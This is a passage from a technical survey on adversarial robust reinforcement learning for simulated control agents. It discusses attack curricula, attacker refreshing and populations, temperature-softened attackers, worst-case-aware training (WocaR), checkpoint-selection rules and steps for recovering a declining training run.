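Here λ is a step size, w controls the pull towards the target, and β measures, on average, how much a slightly larger ε would hurt the agent. When the agent is fragile, β is large and ε rises slowly or falls.

Setting the change to zero gives ε = ε_target − Cβ/(2w), so the curriculum can settle below its target. With γ = 0.99, w = 1 and β = 0.002, it settles about 0.1 below. That may be desirable if the agent can't cope with a larger ε, but an experimenter should check the final training ε before claiming robustness at the target.

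Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1% in return under perturbation. Their baselines include fixed budgets, simple schedules and agents with no robust training, so this average doesn't show how much self-pacing improves on a simple schedule. For observation attacks, the evidence for Wu and Vorobeychik's method is more relevant, but the method requires much more computation.

### The attacker: refreshing, co-training and populations

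If the agent has overfit to one attacker, changing p or ε may not fix it. The easiest remedy is to refresh the attacker by periodically replacing it with a new one trained against the current agent. In the *Off-Policy Actor-Critic* experiments, updating VALT-SOFT's attacker at every step gave good results, and resetting and retraining it every 1,000 to 2,000 steps made training slightly more stable. This is modest support for refreshing. In Go, however, the defender was still vulnerable to rings of stones with slightly different shapes after nine rounds of new attackers.

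Training against a refreshed attacker can still reward an agent for inverting if the attack only aims to change the agent's preferred action, as FGSM does. The attack that Wu and Vorobeychik use in training instead searches for a false observation that leads the agent to actions with low estimated value in the true state. This removes the reward for inverting as long as the value estimates are still correct.

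Co-training replaces these rules with a learned attacker. The table shows the lowest return under attack for two algorithms in the *Off-Policy Actor-Critic* tests. "Penalty" means a penalty on changes in the agent's actions. Many of the co-trained agents also had this penalty.

| Robot | PPO, penalty only | PPO, co-trained | SAC, penalty only | SAC, co-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,528 | 1,806 | 2,947 | 3,198 |
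| Two-legged walker | 281 | 2,359 | 5,180 | 1,343 |
| HalfCheetah runner | 2,839 | 3,504 | 2,026 | 1,823 |
| Four-legged walker | 3,196 | 2,408 | 68 | −354 |

Co-training improved the worst return on three of four robots with PPO but on only one with SAC. It also took more training, with the SAC runner needing 6 million steps with a co-trained attacker and 1 million without. The researchers suspect that the agent and attacker are hard to keep in balance, which is consistent with the survey's explanation of unstable co-training.

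A population of attackers addresses predictability more directly. The experimenter trains several attackers from different seeds and draws one at random for each episode, so a response that works against only one of them earns low reward. Vinitsky and colleagues trained agents against three adversaries, and these agents passed the swap test that their single-adversary agents failed.

Training against several attackers gives each one less practice. With three attackers and the same number of episodes, each plays about a third of them, which may be why the adversaries in the population were weaker. The attackers also need to differ enough to call for different responses, since training against three near-copies would still reward one narrow response. Adding a "null" attacker that changes nothing is an easy way to put clean episodes into the mixture. If the correct responses to different attackers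 conflict, as they do in the left-right task, the agent also needs a memory.

### A constant attack that sharpens gradually

A softer attacker early in training can make an every-step attack easier to learn from. VALT-SOFT's attacker chooses a false observation x from the permitted set with probability proportional to

exp(−V(s, x)/T)

V(s, x) is the expected return if the environment is in state s and the agent acts on observation x. T is the attacker's temperature. If V differs by 8 between two false observations, an attacker with T = 4 chooses the more harmful one about 7.4 times as often. At T = 1,000, it chooses them almost equally often, so the attack is close to random noise.

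*Off-Policy Actor-Critic* compared a fixed temperature T with a falling one on the four-legged walker, with every step of data collection under attack in both cases. When T stayed at 4, three of eight training seeds ended with poor policies. When T fell from 1,000 to 4 during training, all eight learned stably, so training can succeed even under constant attack.

The evidence for the remedy is weaker than those counts suggest. The researchers report that two poor seeds out of eight is typical of their other settings, so the fixed temperature produced only one more than usual. If three failures were distributed at random among these sixteen runs, all three would be in the fixed-temperature group 10% of the time. The median agents' lowest returns under attack hardly differed. They were 3,022 with the falling temperature and 2,908 with the fixed one, each with a standard error of several hundred.

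The benefit, if there is one, is that fewer runs fail. The median can't show this, because when three of eight runs fail, it still falls among the successful ones. That may also explain why the paper's main text describes full attack as ruinous on this robot while an appendix reports a good score for the median agent.

The researchers plausibly argue that a strong attacker at the start makes the agent collect data under attack before it has learned to walk, so the agent can get stuck with a poor policy. Raising ε from zero should help for the same reason, but it may not be reliable, because the simple Atari curriculum failed. Lowering the temperature requires no extra experience, so it is worth trying with any attacker that has a temperature parameter.

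### The objective: worst-case training without attacks

Worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR), which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022, removes the attacker from the agent's practice altogether. The agent plays on clean inputs, and a second value function estimates what a worst-case attacker could do:

Q_w(s, a) = r + γ · E[min over x in B(s′) of Q_w(s′, π(x))]

Here π(x) is the action the agent would take if it saw x. To find the minimum, WocaR calculates which actions a perturbation within the budget could cause, then searches those for the one with the lowest value. The policy maximises a mixture, (1 − κ)Q + κQ_w, and κ and ε rise during training. Including the ordinary value Q keeps clean return in the objective, and the agent can't overfit to a training attacker because there isn't one.

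WocaR takes less training because it has no attacker to train. In the *Off-Policy Actor-Critic* comparison, a two-legged walker trained with WocaR and PPO for 2 million steps earned a reward of 4,579 on clean inputs and 3,791 in the worst case. A walker co-trained with an attacker for 10 million steps earned 3,948 on clean inputs and 2,359 in the worst case.

The WocaR agent did much worse with the four-legged walker. It earned 5,501 on clean inputs and at least 4,496 under random noise and three standard attacks, but one learned attacker reduced its return to −637, lower than an ordinary PPO agent's worst return of −404. Testing with only the standard attacks would have made it look robust.

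During WocaR training, the agent never visits states it could reach only under attack. If a series of false observations tips a walking robot into a posture it has never been in, both its policy and its estimate of the worst case are unreliable there. The best evidence for this is that VALT-SOFT had a very low return under attack on the same robot when all its data came from clean play, even though every update assumed an attacker. WocaR's poor result fits this explanation, although its calculated bounds may also be too loose for an observation of 111 numbers.

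When WocaR was combined with SAC, training went well at first but then collapsed on all four robots as ε grew, even with tighter bounds. The researchers think this happened because the policy update involved no attacker, so the policy never learned to act well on false observations and the worst-case estimates kept falling. An experiment with a related algorithm, VALT-EPS, supports this explanation. Removing the attacker from its policy update cut the four-legged walker's clean return from 6,251 to 3, while removing it only from the value update left the return at 6,318.

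A low clean return can thus occur even when a method trains without an attacker and the agent has none to overfit to. An agent with WocaR's blind spot needs some training episodes under attack, whereas an agent that has seen too many needs fewer.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A training run that ends badly may still have produced a good agent earlier. In classifiers with robust overfitting, the best checkpoint comes well before the end. To choose between agents, Wu and Vorobeychik add the clean return to the average attacked return at the current and previous ε. They consider the clean return crucial because agents that score well on clean inputs also train more stably at the next ε.

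A sum like this can favour an overfitted agent if the attacked return is measured under the training attack. In the earlier invented CartPole example, the blind compensator earns 376 on clean inputs and 316 under the training attack, for a total of 692. The ordinary agent earns 480 and 150, for a total of 630. If the held-out attack is used instead, the ordinary agent scores higher, with a total of 620 against the blind compensator's 486.

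A minimum clean return is safer than a sum, because a large gain under attack can't then make up for a large loss without one. A reasonable rule is:

1. Before training, set the minimum, such as 90% of the baseline policy's clean return.
2. Discard every checkpoint below it.
3. Among the rest, find the highest return under a held-out attack reserved for this choice.
4. If other checkpoints are within two standard errors of the highest, take the one with the best clean return.
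5. Test the chosen checkpoint once, with new episode seeds and a second held-out attack.

For the hopper that Zhang and colleagues followed through training, the rule selects the checkpoint at 80%. An ordinary hopper with a memory earned 3,060 on clean inputs, so the minimum is 2,754, which excludes the checkpoint at 40%. Of the four remaining checkpoints, the one at 80% has the highest returns both under Robust Sarsa and on clean inputs.

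The selection attack shouldn't depend on gradients alone. One of Wu and Vorobeychik's Pong agents had gradients close to zero almost everywhere, which left a gradient attack with no useful direction to follow. They therefore reported each agent's lowest return under four attacks, including one that tries 1,000 random starting points for every observation.

### When a run is already in decline

The following sequence starts from the measurements and changes as little as possible:

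1. Save the agent, the attacker and the replay buffer. If an attack schedule is still running or the buffer still holds records from before the attack, let the run continue until both have finished.
2. Measure the clean, attacked and held-out returns of the current agent and of the baseline policy.
3. If the clean return has fallen while the attacked return has risen and the held-out return hasn't, go back to the last checkpoint above the clean minimum. Restart from there with half the episodes clean. If the decline returns, refresh the attacker or use a population.
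4. If the clean return is steady but the held-out return hasn't improved, keep the current agent. Vary the attack's strength first, then its method.
5. If all three returns have fallen and the baseline policy now does better under the current attack, treat it as failed learning. Go back to the checkpoint before the fall, restore or empty the buffer, and restart with a smaller ε or a higher attacker temperature.
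6. If the clean return has fallen but the held-out return has risen, the agent is probably paying the price of robustness. Reduce ε or raise α only if the clean loss is too large for the task.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint is usually quicker than training the current agent on clean inputs until it recovers. In the left-right task, a policy that almost always inverts is slow to start obeying again, for the same reason it was slow to start inverting when it almost always obeyed.

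With any change, the experimenter should also continue a copy of the run with the old settings, and use several training seeds for both versions. The hopper recovered from its dip at 40% of training without any intervention. If someone had lowered p at that point without keeping an unchanged copy running, the recovery would have looked like proof that the change worked.
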